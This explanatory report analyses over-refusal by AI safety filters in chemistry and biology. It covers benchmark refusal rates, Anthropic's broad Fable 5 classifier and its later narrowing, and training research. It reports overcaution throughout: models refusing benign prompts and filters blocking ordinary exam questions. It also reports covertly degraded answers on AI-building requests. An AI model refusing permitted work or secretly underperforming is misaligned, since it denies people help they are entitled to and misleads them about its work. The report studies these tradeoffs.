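SynthRefusal's harmless targets may differ from its controlled ones in many ways besides danger, such as size or how often they appear in textbooks. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this problem for protein design with 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same and the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a more dangerous organism, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen.

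They also checked that the three groups of prompts had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared in only one group, so if a model refuses one version and answers another, the target is the likely reason. They ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models and used Youden's *J* to measure how well each model separates the groups. *J* is the refusal rate on the most dangerous group minus the rate on the benign group, and it gives the same ranking as the loss formula above when *w* = 1.

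A separate set of 15 prompts contained open requests for help with something harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. These tested whether a model could refuse at all.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
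| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |

The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of added caution with no measured benefit. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could only add refusals elsewhere. It consistently refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, and didn't stop refusing any. Someone who saw only the overall refusal rate rise from 75% to 91% might have mistaken this for a safety improvement.

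Gemini 3.1 Pro's low *J* is harder to interpret. Gemini answered most of the dual-use prompts but refused nearly all the openly harmful ones. Some dual-use prompts ask for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin, which is also how a researcher might begin work on an antidote or a detector. If those requests should be answered, Gemini is one of the best models in the table. Subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on openly harmful ones would give 0.92, second only to Grok's 0.97.

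Refusal rates depended on the task even when the target was harmless. With ordinary human proteins, Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all of the few requests to make a protein more stable. SynthRefusal can't measure this effect in chemistry because it has only one task. Biology results can't substitute for tests of other chemistry tasks, since refusal rates can differ widely between the two fields. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of benign protein prompts but only 7% of benign molecules in SynthRefusal.

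A chemistry version could pair each controlled molecule with a harmless one of similar size, complexity and familiarity, and make the same request about both. It could also vary the task, from making a substance to detecting it, disposing of it or treating exposure to it. Researchers could then tell whether a refusal came from the molecule, the task or the combination. As in RefusalBench, a few openly harmful prompts would show whether a model that rarely refuses was distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones or had no safeguards.

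### Are the labels right?

Every two-sided score depends on the requests being sorted correctly. In SynthRefusal, "benign" describes the target molecule, not every step in its synthesis. Making a harmless product may require a toxic reagent or involve a dangerous intermediate, and some harmless molecules can be used to make harmful ones. A few refusals of benign targets might therefore be defensible.

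This probably doesn't account for most of Fable 5's refusals. Fable 5 refused 39% of the 50 benign molecules, or roughly 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 refused none of them. With only 50 molecules, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but even the low end of that range is well above GPT-5.5's 7%.

The labels for controlled targets are more doubtful. Sports authorities ban substances because they give athletes an unfair advantage or endanger their health, and their list includes ordinary medicines such as insulin. GPT-5.5 refused 42% of the targets in the sports category but between 92% and 97% in each of the other four categories. Leaving out the sports category raises GPT-5.5's average refusal rate on controlled targets from 85% to about 96%, and Fable 5's from 94% to about 98%. Fable 5's advantage in detection then shrinks from nine points to about three, while its disadvantage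 on benign targets stays the same.

US drug law reserves Schedule I for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, while Schedule IV includes widely prescribed sedatives such as diazepam. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 87% of Schedule I targets and 21% of Schedule IV targets. The index counts the lower figure as a weakness, but a model whose refusals depended on how dangerous each drug is would also refuse Schedule IV targets less often.

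Onepot AI has an interest in the outcome because it uses language models to plan syntheses, and refusals disrupt that work. A benchmark that draws attention to over-refusal could encourage developers to loosen their filters. The company keeps the benchmark private, which helps keep the questions out of training data but makes it hard for outsiders to check the labels. RefusalBench also comes from a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, whose researchers began with the complaint that some models refuse routine research.

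The design of SynthRefusal partly protects against this bias. A permissive model gets a poor index, and the highest score on designer drugs went to Fable 5, one of the models most likely to refuse a chemist. The choices that matter most also work against the company's interest, because counting sports substances and unscheduled supplements as targets to refuse makes cautious models look better. An independent group could settle much of the doubt by having chemists, clinicians and weapons specialists label the same molecules without seeing any model's response, then publishing how often the specialists disagreed.

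## What happened when Anthropic blocked broadly and then narrowed its filter?

In June 2026 Anthropic accepted a very large number of false positives from its filter so that it could release a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, sooner. It narrowed the filter two months later. The release is an unusually well-documented case of a developer trading false positives against false negatives in a public product. Most of the published evidence concerns biology, but the launch filter also covered chemistry.

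### A deliberately broad start

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to answer instead, with a notice to the user.

Anthropic's biology classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky biological research and models had become better at practical scientific work. For the time being, Fable 5 would hand over "most requests related to biology and chemistry". In its August account of the launch, the company went further, saying it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries.

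Anthropic admitted in the announcement that the filter was too broad, and said this was to release the model safely as soon as possible. It also reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers every classifier and every subject, so it is of little use for judging the effect on chemistry. If physics and chemistry made up about 2% of use, as in the public chat collections, Anthropic could have redirected every chemistry session, and those sessions would have accounted for less than half of the remaining 5%.

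The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic meant to redirect, so it is not a false-positive rate. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a June news report, the company did not immediately respond when asked to quantify refusals. The report put the number of users at 18 to 30 million. If 1% of them ran into a false alarm, 180,000 to 300,000 people would be affected.

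### What outsiders measured in June

The most direct evidence on chemistry comes from a small test published anonymously online. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the broad exam collection on which Anthropic had tested its 2025 classifiers. The tester sent Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, one at a time, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and told them to reply with only a letter.

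| Exam subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

One of the nine blocked chemistry questions asked why infrared spectroscopy is useful. Chemistry students learn early about this technique, which identifies features of a molecule from the infrared light the molecule absorbs. Another was about the phase rule, which gives the number of phases, such as solid, liquid and gas, that can exist together at equilibrium. Neither topic is hazardous, and a one-letter answer could hardly have helped anyone build a weapon.

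Nine out of 15 is 60%, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 80%. That range assumes the questions were chosen at random, but they were the first 15 in a file and may not be typical. The tester also warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time, so the results describe only the configuration tested.

Even the bottom of the range is far above the 1.5% of MMLU chemistry questions that the 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged. But the earlier filter targeted chemical weapons, while Fable 5's was meant to catch most chemistry, and 60% can fairly be called "most". The spectroscopy question would ordinarily count as a false positive, but the filter was working as intended in catching it.

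Professional evaluators ran into the same filter. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results:

- Artificial Analysis, which runs a composite of ten tests, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.
- Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

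Vals AI also scored Fable 5 two ways on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap means that Fable 5 refused at least about 38% of the questions.

Many of the refused questions must have been outside biology, which makes up about a tenth of GPQA Diamond. Even if Fable 5 refused every biology question, it must also have refused chemistry and physics questions amounting to more than a quarter of the whole set. Chemistry makes up a little under half of the set, so if all the remaining refusals were in chemistry, the model refused about 60% of the chemistry questions. The exact match with the anonymous test is partly luck, because some physics questions may have triggered the filter too. Still, two very different sources suggest that the filter blocked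 roughly half of ordinary academic chemistry.

On 12 June the White House issued a directive banning foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The company later restored access. The suspension was unrelated to false positives, but it gave most users little time with the broad filter, so the launch period is a poor guide to how months of normal use would have gone.

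### The August rewrite

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke by early August. One observer quipped that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. More seriously, users described sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. The anonymous tester had seen the likely cause: each block in that test returned an error message with no answer from Opus. When several AI agents work together, one such error can halt the whole job.

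Anthropic's update reached its own apps on 6 August. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the benign uses it should allow, and had asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. The exceptions covered everyday health and education, such as interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. Doctors and nurses would also get more help with clinical work.

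In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Total fallbacks, which include those from the other classifiers, fell far less on the API (the interface developers use to connect their own software) than on Claude.ai. A likely reason is that biology caused a smaller share of the API's fallbacks. For example, if biology accounted for 80% of fallbacks on one service and 20% on another, an 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks would reduce the total by 68% on the first and 17% on the second.

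Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That excludes professional research, most of which the filter still redirects. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 original fallbacks came from elementary questions and 100 from research. An 85% cut in the first group alone would leave 235 fallbacks, a total drop of about 77%. Both descriptions can be accurate only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions, which would mean the launch filter mostly redirected people who were studying or worried about their health.

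### The safety margin

The new filter still blocks some requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. Anthropic illustrated this with a diagram that orders content from clearly benign, through very likely benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to catch everything dual-use or harmful, plus the benign content closest to dual-use, which serves as a safety margin.

A margin makes sense because scores are imprecise and attackers disguise their requests. Suppose openly dual-use questions score above 0.6, but a disguised one can score as low as 0.4. A boundary at 0.6 would miss the disguised question, while one at 0.3 would catch it but also catch a pharmacy student's harmless question that scores 0.35. Better training can move the scores of these two questions further apart, which lets the developer narrow the margin.

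Anthropic says the August update worked this way, using a classifier that had become better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. The update moved the boundary closer to dual-use content but kept some margin.

Toxicology, molecular design and virology remained restricted. The first two are the closest to chemistry, so the update may have helped least the professionals whose work most resembles a chemist's. A medical student can now ask Fable 5 about liver function, but a toxicologist who studies how a solvent damages the liver should still expect an answer from Opus, and Anthropic's definition of a false positive does not include that fallback.

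### What Anthropic left out

The August announcement doesn't say how often the launch filter flagged chemistry questions, how often the new one does, or whether "biology-related" fallbacks include them. The help page for Fable 5 adds to the uncertainty, because it doesn't list chemistry as a restricted subject but says flagged chemistry requests go to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

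Outside tests don't show how the narrower filter treats legitimate chemistry. SynthRefusal found that Fable 5 refused 39% of requests to make benign molecules, but it used the older filter. Repeating the anonymous test would be an easy first step, since its author described a reusable script. If the 85% cut applied equally to chemistry, the number of blocked questions would fall from nine of 15 to one or two, a change large enough to detect even in a test that small.

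The company also did not publish how the false negative rate changed. It verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 99% or 85%. Narrowing a filter usually makes it miss more dangerous requests, and readers can't tell how many more without knowing the share it caught before and after the change, measured on the same test set. The update is strong evidence only that false positives fell in elementary biology.

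### From Fable 5.1 to the November pause

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the August biology filter and still redirected requests for research and development in the life sciences. Its screening changed mainly in cybersecurity, where Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Vetted life scientists could seek access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards designed for professional research.

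By then Anthropic was confident enough in the biology filter to charge for its refusals. Under the billing rules on the help page, users pay for a request that the biology classifier blocks before any answer begins, which is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. They don't pay when the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request at the same stage. Anthropic says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no numbers. A toxicologist with a legitimate question may therefore pay twice, once for the refused request and once for the answer from Opus.

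Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through an expanded verification programme. After five months, Anthropic had broadly settled on a general model that answers elementary questions and a restricted one for vetted professionals.

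Three weeks later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say which classifiers fell short, or whether they missed too much, blocked too much or both. Missed attacks are the likelier problem, since the passage concerns misuse.

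The pause departs from Anthropic's choice in June, when it released the model despite having an imprecise filter, and set that filter very wide. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues more generally for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. There may also be a practical reason. A very wide filter is workable in biology and chemistry because it inconveniences only a small share of users, but blocking most programming questions to prevent cyberattacks would make the product useless to many customers.

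### Does the evidence of danger carry over to chemistry?

The case for accepting so many false positives depends on uplift, the help an AI system gives someone beyond what they could get without it. Anthropic says its assessments found that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. Almost all the evidence in its two main announcements is about biology.

The launch announcement details an experiment in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a simple virus that delivers gene therapies. The test used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models, the group that includes Fable 5, outperformed specialised protein models even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic concluded that the same ability could help someone design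 a dangerous virus.

The result is indirect evidence even for biology, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict here, and predicting a trait falls far short of making a working pathogen. It is weaker evidence still for chemical weapons, because a model's skill at predicting how a protein shell assembles is a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risks together. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests measured its abilities, and an exercise pairing PhD biologists with AI experts checked whether the model could match human specialists. The model was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in Anthropic's safety policy. The announcement gives one verdict for both kinds of weapon, and the specialists it mentions are biologists. OpenAI's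 system card for GPT-5.6 also rates the two risks together. When the categories are combined, strong evidence about biology can determine how cautiously a developer treats chemistry.

Reports of real attempts also concern biology. According to a September news story carried by the Florida broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. In October, Amodei said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

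Some of this concern probably extends to chemistry. A model that is better at planning experiments and working out why they failed should be better at both biology and chemistry, and designing small molecules is chemistry. Anthropic also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states probably have active offensive programmes for both biological and chemical weapons. The company argues that frontier AI could speed up these programmes. But a state with such a programme already employs chemists, so a chatbot may help it less than it would help a lone amateur.

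The main reason for treating the two subjects differently is scale. An infection can spread from person to person, so a small release could become an epidemic. A toxic chemical harms only the people it reaches, so a very large attack needs a large amount of it. That requires raw materials, equipment and storage, which written advice can't supply and which suppliers and inspectors may notice. A chemical attack can still kill many people, but the worst case is smaller.

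This difference should affect the filter's threshold. If a missed chemical request does a hundredth of the expected harm of a missed biological one, then under the cost rule a chemical request should have to be about a hundred times more likely to cause harm before the filter blocks it. A filter tuned correctly for biology would then block far too much chemistry. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real one.

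When a question falls back from Fable 5 to Opus, the gain in safety depends on how much less help Opus would give. For the infrared spectroscopy question there is no difference, since Opus 4.8 answered it too. For an advanced question about making or spreading a toxic agent, the difference might be large, although Opus has safeguards of its own. To justify a wide chemistry filter, Anthropic would need to show that Fable 5 gives substantially more help with chemical weapons than Opus does. In its launch and update announcements, Anthropic makes that argument only for biology.

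### The dispute over costs

Anthropic defends the broad filter by citing the danger of catastrophic misuse and the fact that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. During a delay, chemists would have kept using Opus for everything. With the broad filter, only their flagged questions went to Opus, and the rest went to Fable 5. Compared with a delay, the filter left chemists no worse off and programmers much better off.

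However, the comparison assumes that blocked requests pass smoothly to Opus, and some users instead got an error that stopped their work. It also weakens with time, because a delay of a few months would have ended by the autumn, when toxicology and molecular design were still off limits. For toxicologists, the relevant alternative is now a more precise filter or quicker access to the unrestricted version, rather than a late release.

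Lost teaching is the drawback with the strongest evidence. The anonymous tester concluded that tutoring and coursework help were largely unusable in the affected subjects. That seems fair for someone who needed Fable 5 itself and had no working fallback. But a student in Anthropic's apps still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which had answered all 120 exam questions, though the test didn't record whether its answers were correct. The educational loss was probably small for most coursework.

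The effect on research is harder to assess. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of switching models. It still suggests that scientists with long, difficult projects lost more than students with textbook questions. Nobody has shown how many chemistry projects the filter delayed or prevented.

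The harshest criticism was about a different restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had been quietly giving weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to develop an AI scientist, objected that it would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the view that talk of AI safety is used to justify monopoly. Within a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

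The chemistry filter already told users when it switched models, so these objections don't apply to it directly. Still, the episode suggests that trust depends on more than the number of people affected. The visible filter affected many more people than the hidden limit, which applied to a tiny share of traffic, yet it drew mostly complaints and jokes rather than anger. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

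Critics also worry that users will move to models that refuse less. Amodei has acknowledged that biologists joke about Anthropic's safeguards and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point for their own models. This does not show how many chemists have switched. Those who have may now be using a system with weaker screening, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused almost nothing in SynthRefusal.

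People with harmful aims can use the same alternatives, so the filter prevents harm only while Fable 5 can give help that less guarded models can't. Anthropic says this is true for biological weapons. In cybersecurity the lead may already be short, since the company said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If less guarded models catch up in chemistry too, the wide filter will hinder legitimate chemists as much as before and protect fewer people.

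## Can a system separate a hazardous molecule from a harmful purpose?

Whether a chemistry request is dangerous depends on whether the substance is hazardous and whether the request seeks operational help, meaning practical instructions for making or using the substance. A substance list covers only the first criterion. A screen could check each criterion separately and refuse only requests that meet both.

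| | Seeks operational help | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous substance | How to make a nerve agent: refuse | How nerve-agent antidotes work: answer |
| Harmless substance | How to make aspirin in a school laboratory: answer | Why aspirin can irritate the stomach: answer |

A filter that checks only for the substance refuses the whole top row, and one that checks only for laboratory instructions refuses the whole left column. The combined rule refuses only the top-left box. It comes closer to the Convention's test of purpose than a list does, but it isn't equivalent, because the text of a request usually shows whether someone wants instructions but rarely proves why.

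Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give each conversation one label for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and another for content, meaning harmful material anywhere in the conversation. A single label couldn't record the difference between a refused request for a nerve agent, which shows only intent, and an honest question about a laboratory accident that draws out a full synthesis, which shows only harmful content. With separate labels, a filter could block the synthesis without treating the user as a suspect. Berlin and Swanda tested their labels on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so evidence for chemistry has to come from elsewhere.

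### Training a chemistry model on both questions

*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built the distinction between a hazardous molecule and a harmful purpose into a model's training. The group, mostly at Beihang University, worked with molecular multimodal models, which can take in text and molecular graphs (maps of a molecule's atoms and bonds). Their dataset, SafeMolBench, has 3,702 samples in three groups. It includes 618 hazardous molecules: 291 controlled drugs, 264 chemical weapons or poisons, and 63 explosives.

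| Group | Samples | Molecule | Request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,236 | Hazardous | Experimental procedure | Refuse |
| Allowed | 1,236 | Hazardous | Conceptual question | Answer |
| Ordinary | 1,230 | Safe | Experimental procedure | Answer |

A model can't identify the harmful requests by wording alone, because the ordinary requests use the same instruction templates, or by molecule alone, because the allowed requests concern the same molecules. The researchers also kept all the samples about any one hazardous molecule in the same part of the data, so the hazardous molecules in the test did not appear in the safety training.

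They left the language model and the graph encoder unchanged and trained four small parts around them. Two were classification heads, which read the model's internal state much as probes do. One estimates the probability that the molecule is hazardous, and the other the probability that the request seeks an actionable procedure. The training minimised a combined loss, a number that grows with the model's mistakes:

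*L* = *L*_answer + 0.01 *L*_match + 0.2 *L*_hazard + 0.1 *L*_operation.

*L*_answer is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct response, which is a refusal for the harmful group and a real answer for the other two. *L*_hazard and *L*_operation have the same form. If *y* is the true label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *p* is the head's estimate, the loss on one sample is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

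When a molecule is hazardous, an estimated hazard probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training therefore strongly corrects the model for misjudging the hazard, separately from any correction for its final answer.

*L*_match deals with the two forms of input. A model might learn to be careful when it reads about a molecule but not when it receives the graph. The researchers measured the average similarity among the internal representations of graphs, *K*_GG, among those of text, *K*_TT, and between the two kinds, *K*_GT, and set

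*L*_match = *K*_GG + *K*_TT − 2*K*_GT.

If the similarity is 0.8 between graphs, 0.8 between texts, and only 0.5 between graphs and texts, the loss is 0.6. It falls to zero when the graph-text similarity also reaches 0.8. The whole process took under four hours on one graphics processor, compared with 576 processor-hours for the original model.

### Fewer misses, more refusals of ordinary chemistry

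The researchers applied the method to two existing models. Omni-Mol handles many chemistry tasks, while the researchers describe ReactXT as specialised in one. Each table cell gives the rate before and after the safety training.

| Model and input | Harmful requests attempted | Allowed questions refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Mol, text only | 50% → 0% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 15.6% |
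| Omni-Mol, text and graph | 92% → 2% | 5% → 1% | 0% → 10.7% |
| ReactXT, text only | 83% → 9% | not reported | 0.8% → 37.7% |
| ReactXT, text and graph | 46% → 12% | not reported | 0% → 35.3% |

Omni-Mol did well in the right-hand box of the top row. Its refusal rate fell to 1%, a drop of only a few requests out of 100, since the original model rarely refused such questions. More importantly, the model learned to refuse almost every harmful request without starting to refuse allowed questions about the same molecules. Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, also attempted none of the harmful requests, but it refused 37% of the allowed questions and every ordinary one.

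The false positives appeared in the bottom row instead, among the ordinary requests. After training, Omni-Mol refused 19 of these 122 requests from text and 13 with a graph, while ReactXT refused more than a third. The untrained ReactXT would have served a chemist better for routine procedures because it almost never refused.

An obvious explanation would be that the refused molecules look like dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues checked this with Tanimoto similarity, which compares the small structural fragments in two molecules. If one molecule has *a* fragments, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, the similarity is

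*T* = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*),

so identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Measured against the hazardous molecules in the training data, the refused molecules averaged 0.28 and the answered ones 0.25. The highest score among the refused molecules was 0.64, so resemblance may explain an occasional case, but it can't explain most of them. The refusals also split fairly evenly between the two instruction templates, at 11 and 8 for text alone.

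The most likely remaining cause is a general tendency to refuse requests for procedures. The model had seen over a thousand training examples in which the right response to such a request was to refuse. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers replaced the familiar templates with six new instructions, refusals of ordinary requests roughly doubled, to 30.3% and 24.6%, while the model still attempted at most 4% of the harmful ones. One of the new instructions sounds suspicious whatever the molecule, so refusing it isn't clearly a mistake. But if the six were used equally often, that instruction could account for only about 17 percentage points of either refusal rate.

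More training data didn't solve the problem either. As the training set grew, refusals of allowed questions tended to fall, but refusals of ordinary requests rose.

The separate heads for hazard and operation contributed less than the design suggests. Without them, Omni-Mol refused 21 ordinary requests instead of 19 from text, and 18 instead of 13 with a graph. It still attempted none of the harmful requests. Differences this small could be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples, which pair the same molecule with different requests and the same request with different molecules. Removing *L*_match had a larger effect. With a graph, attempts at harmful requests rose from 2% to 16%, while refusals of ordinary ones fell from 10.7% to 4.9%.

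The model's apparent ability to judge hazard may also reflect where its data came from. Software generated the reaction details for the hazardous molecules, whereas the ordinary samples came from Omni-Mol's own data. The model could have learned to tell these sources apart rather than to recognise danger. A test using hazardous and ordinary molecules from one source would settle this.

Training can also make a model's answers to legitimate chemistry questions less accurate without making it refuse them. The trained Omni-Mol kept more than 80% of its original performance on 14 of 16 chemistry tasks, but only 37% on calculating polar surface area, which drug designers use to predict absorption.

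### Answering the safe reading of an alarming question

SafeMol's model ultimately either answers or refuses. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained general language models to consider the possible contexts of a request and answer for the safe one. Their dataset has about 16,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, in 44 categories.

One language model generated prompts that sounded alarming but were harmless, and another tried to judge whether each was really unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and it passed a further check for harmlessness. Human annotators then reviewed the 1,100 prompts reserved for testing. Because of this selection, the test is much harder than ordinary traffic, and its refusal rates don't predict how often a typical user would be refused.

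Among the 29 models tested, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%, but the test has no dangerous prompts, and the same model gave rule-breaking answers to most of SoSBench's chemistry questions. Model size made no consistent difference. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 78% of the prompts, while one with 405 billion complied with 56%.

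The training answers distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of a question, answer the safe one in detail, explain the concern about the other, and close with a note of caution. If a user asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed, a model trained this way might explain which products to keep apart and what to do after exposure, but not how to produce the gas in quantity.

After training on 1,300 such examples mixed with 12,000 ordinary ones, Llama-3 8B gave a useful response to 99% of FalseReject's test prompts, up from 57% with ordinary examples alone. Its score on a difficult part of OR-Bench rose from 45% to 65%, which is probably a better guide to how well the training carries over to other prompts, because OR-Bench's prompts come from a different source. Safety on four sets of toxic prompts stayed at 95% or higher. A version of the data made for reasoning models mainly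 improved safety. Llama-3 8B responded safely to between 17% and 38% of the toxic prompts when trained only on general reasoning examples, and to at least 97% when FalseReject was added.

Both errors fell together partly because Zhang and colleagues counted a safe partial answer as a success on both harmless and toxic prompts. A model that gave only safe partial answers would score 100% on both, and the training encourages roughly that kind of answer. Such an answer may be enough for a worried parent but may not help a process chemist who asked for a reaction temperature. Weidener and colleagues found a pattern of such hedged, partial help on dual-use protein requests in nine of 18 frontier models.

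### Identifying the intent before giving a verdict

Later work examines why alarming details override context. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues inside harmful training prompts, which a model learns to associate with refusing. Putting the same cues into harmless training examples reduced over-refusal. If a request for a procedure is such a cue in SafeMol, training on harmless procedures in a much wider range of wordings might help, though nobody has tried this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer false refusals when the training examples explain what is wrong with a harmful request but leave out the statement of refusal.

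In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) changed the classifier instead. They had people read 1,275 difficult prompts, write a sentence on what each user was trying to achieve, and label each prompt safe or harmful. They then trained classifiers to output the user's intent before a verdict. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high.

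Their best classifier averaged 0.836 across five general safety benchmarks, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4. A version that also stated an intent, but was rewarded only for the right format and verdict, averaged 0.818. Rewarding an accurate statement of intent helped most on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, where it raised F1 from 0.904 to 0.958, but it slightly lowered the score on two of the other benchmarks.

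A classifier can identify the user's aim correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In a few cases, a simpler classifier described a harmless purpose almost exactly as the best one did, then labelled the prompt harmful anyway. About 30% of the simpler classifier's errors also persisted under all three of the more advanced training methods that Ferrao and colleagues examined. Many of these errors involved dual-use requests or harmless prompts with alarming words, both of which a chemistry filter has to handle every day.

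*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) offers a reason for the difficulty. A model's representations of wrongly refused prompts lie between those of malicious and benign prompts, so training involves the same trade-off as moving a threshold.

### A purpose that nobody can check

Better training can't recover information that isn't in the text. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same query with a benign and a malicious motive, and one of its examples is an ordinary question about lighting a fire without matches. If two people send identical messages and nothing else distinguishes them, any screen must treat them the same way.

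People don't agree on such cases either. When two annotators labelled the same prompt in a study by Ferrao and colleagues, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Berlin and Swanda gave three annotators a detailed rulebook for non-violent crime, a broad category that can include making drugs, and the annotators disagreed about intent in 30% of conversations. Three language models given the same rulebook disagreed in 8%. More consistent labels make a filter more predictable, but all three models could agree and still misjudge the writer's intent.

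A user can state a purpose, and the statement carries some information. How much depends on who makes it:

new odds of harm = old odds × (share of harmful users who state it / share of harmless users who state it).

Suppose 1 chemistry request in 10,000 is harmful and 20% of honest users mention a professional reason. If only 2% of harmful users do, a request that includes a reason has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. If half of harmful users start giving a reason because the filter rewards it, that chance rises to about 1 in 4,000, which is higher than for the average request. Giving much weight to an unverified claim encourages harmful users to make it, which makes the claim worthless as evidence, and honest chemists then lose the benefit of stating their reasons.

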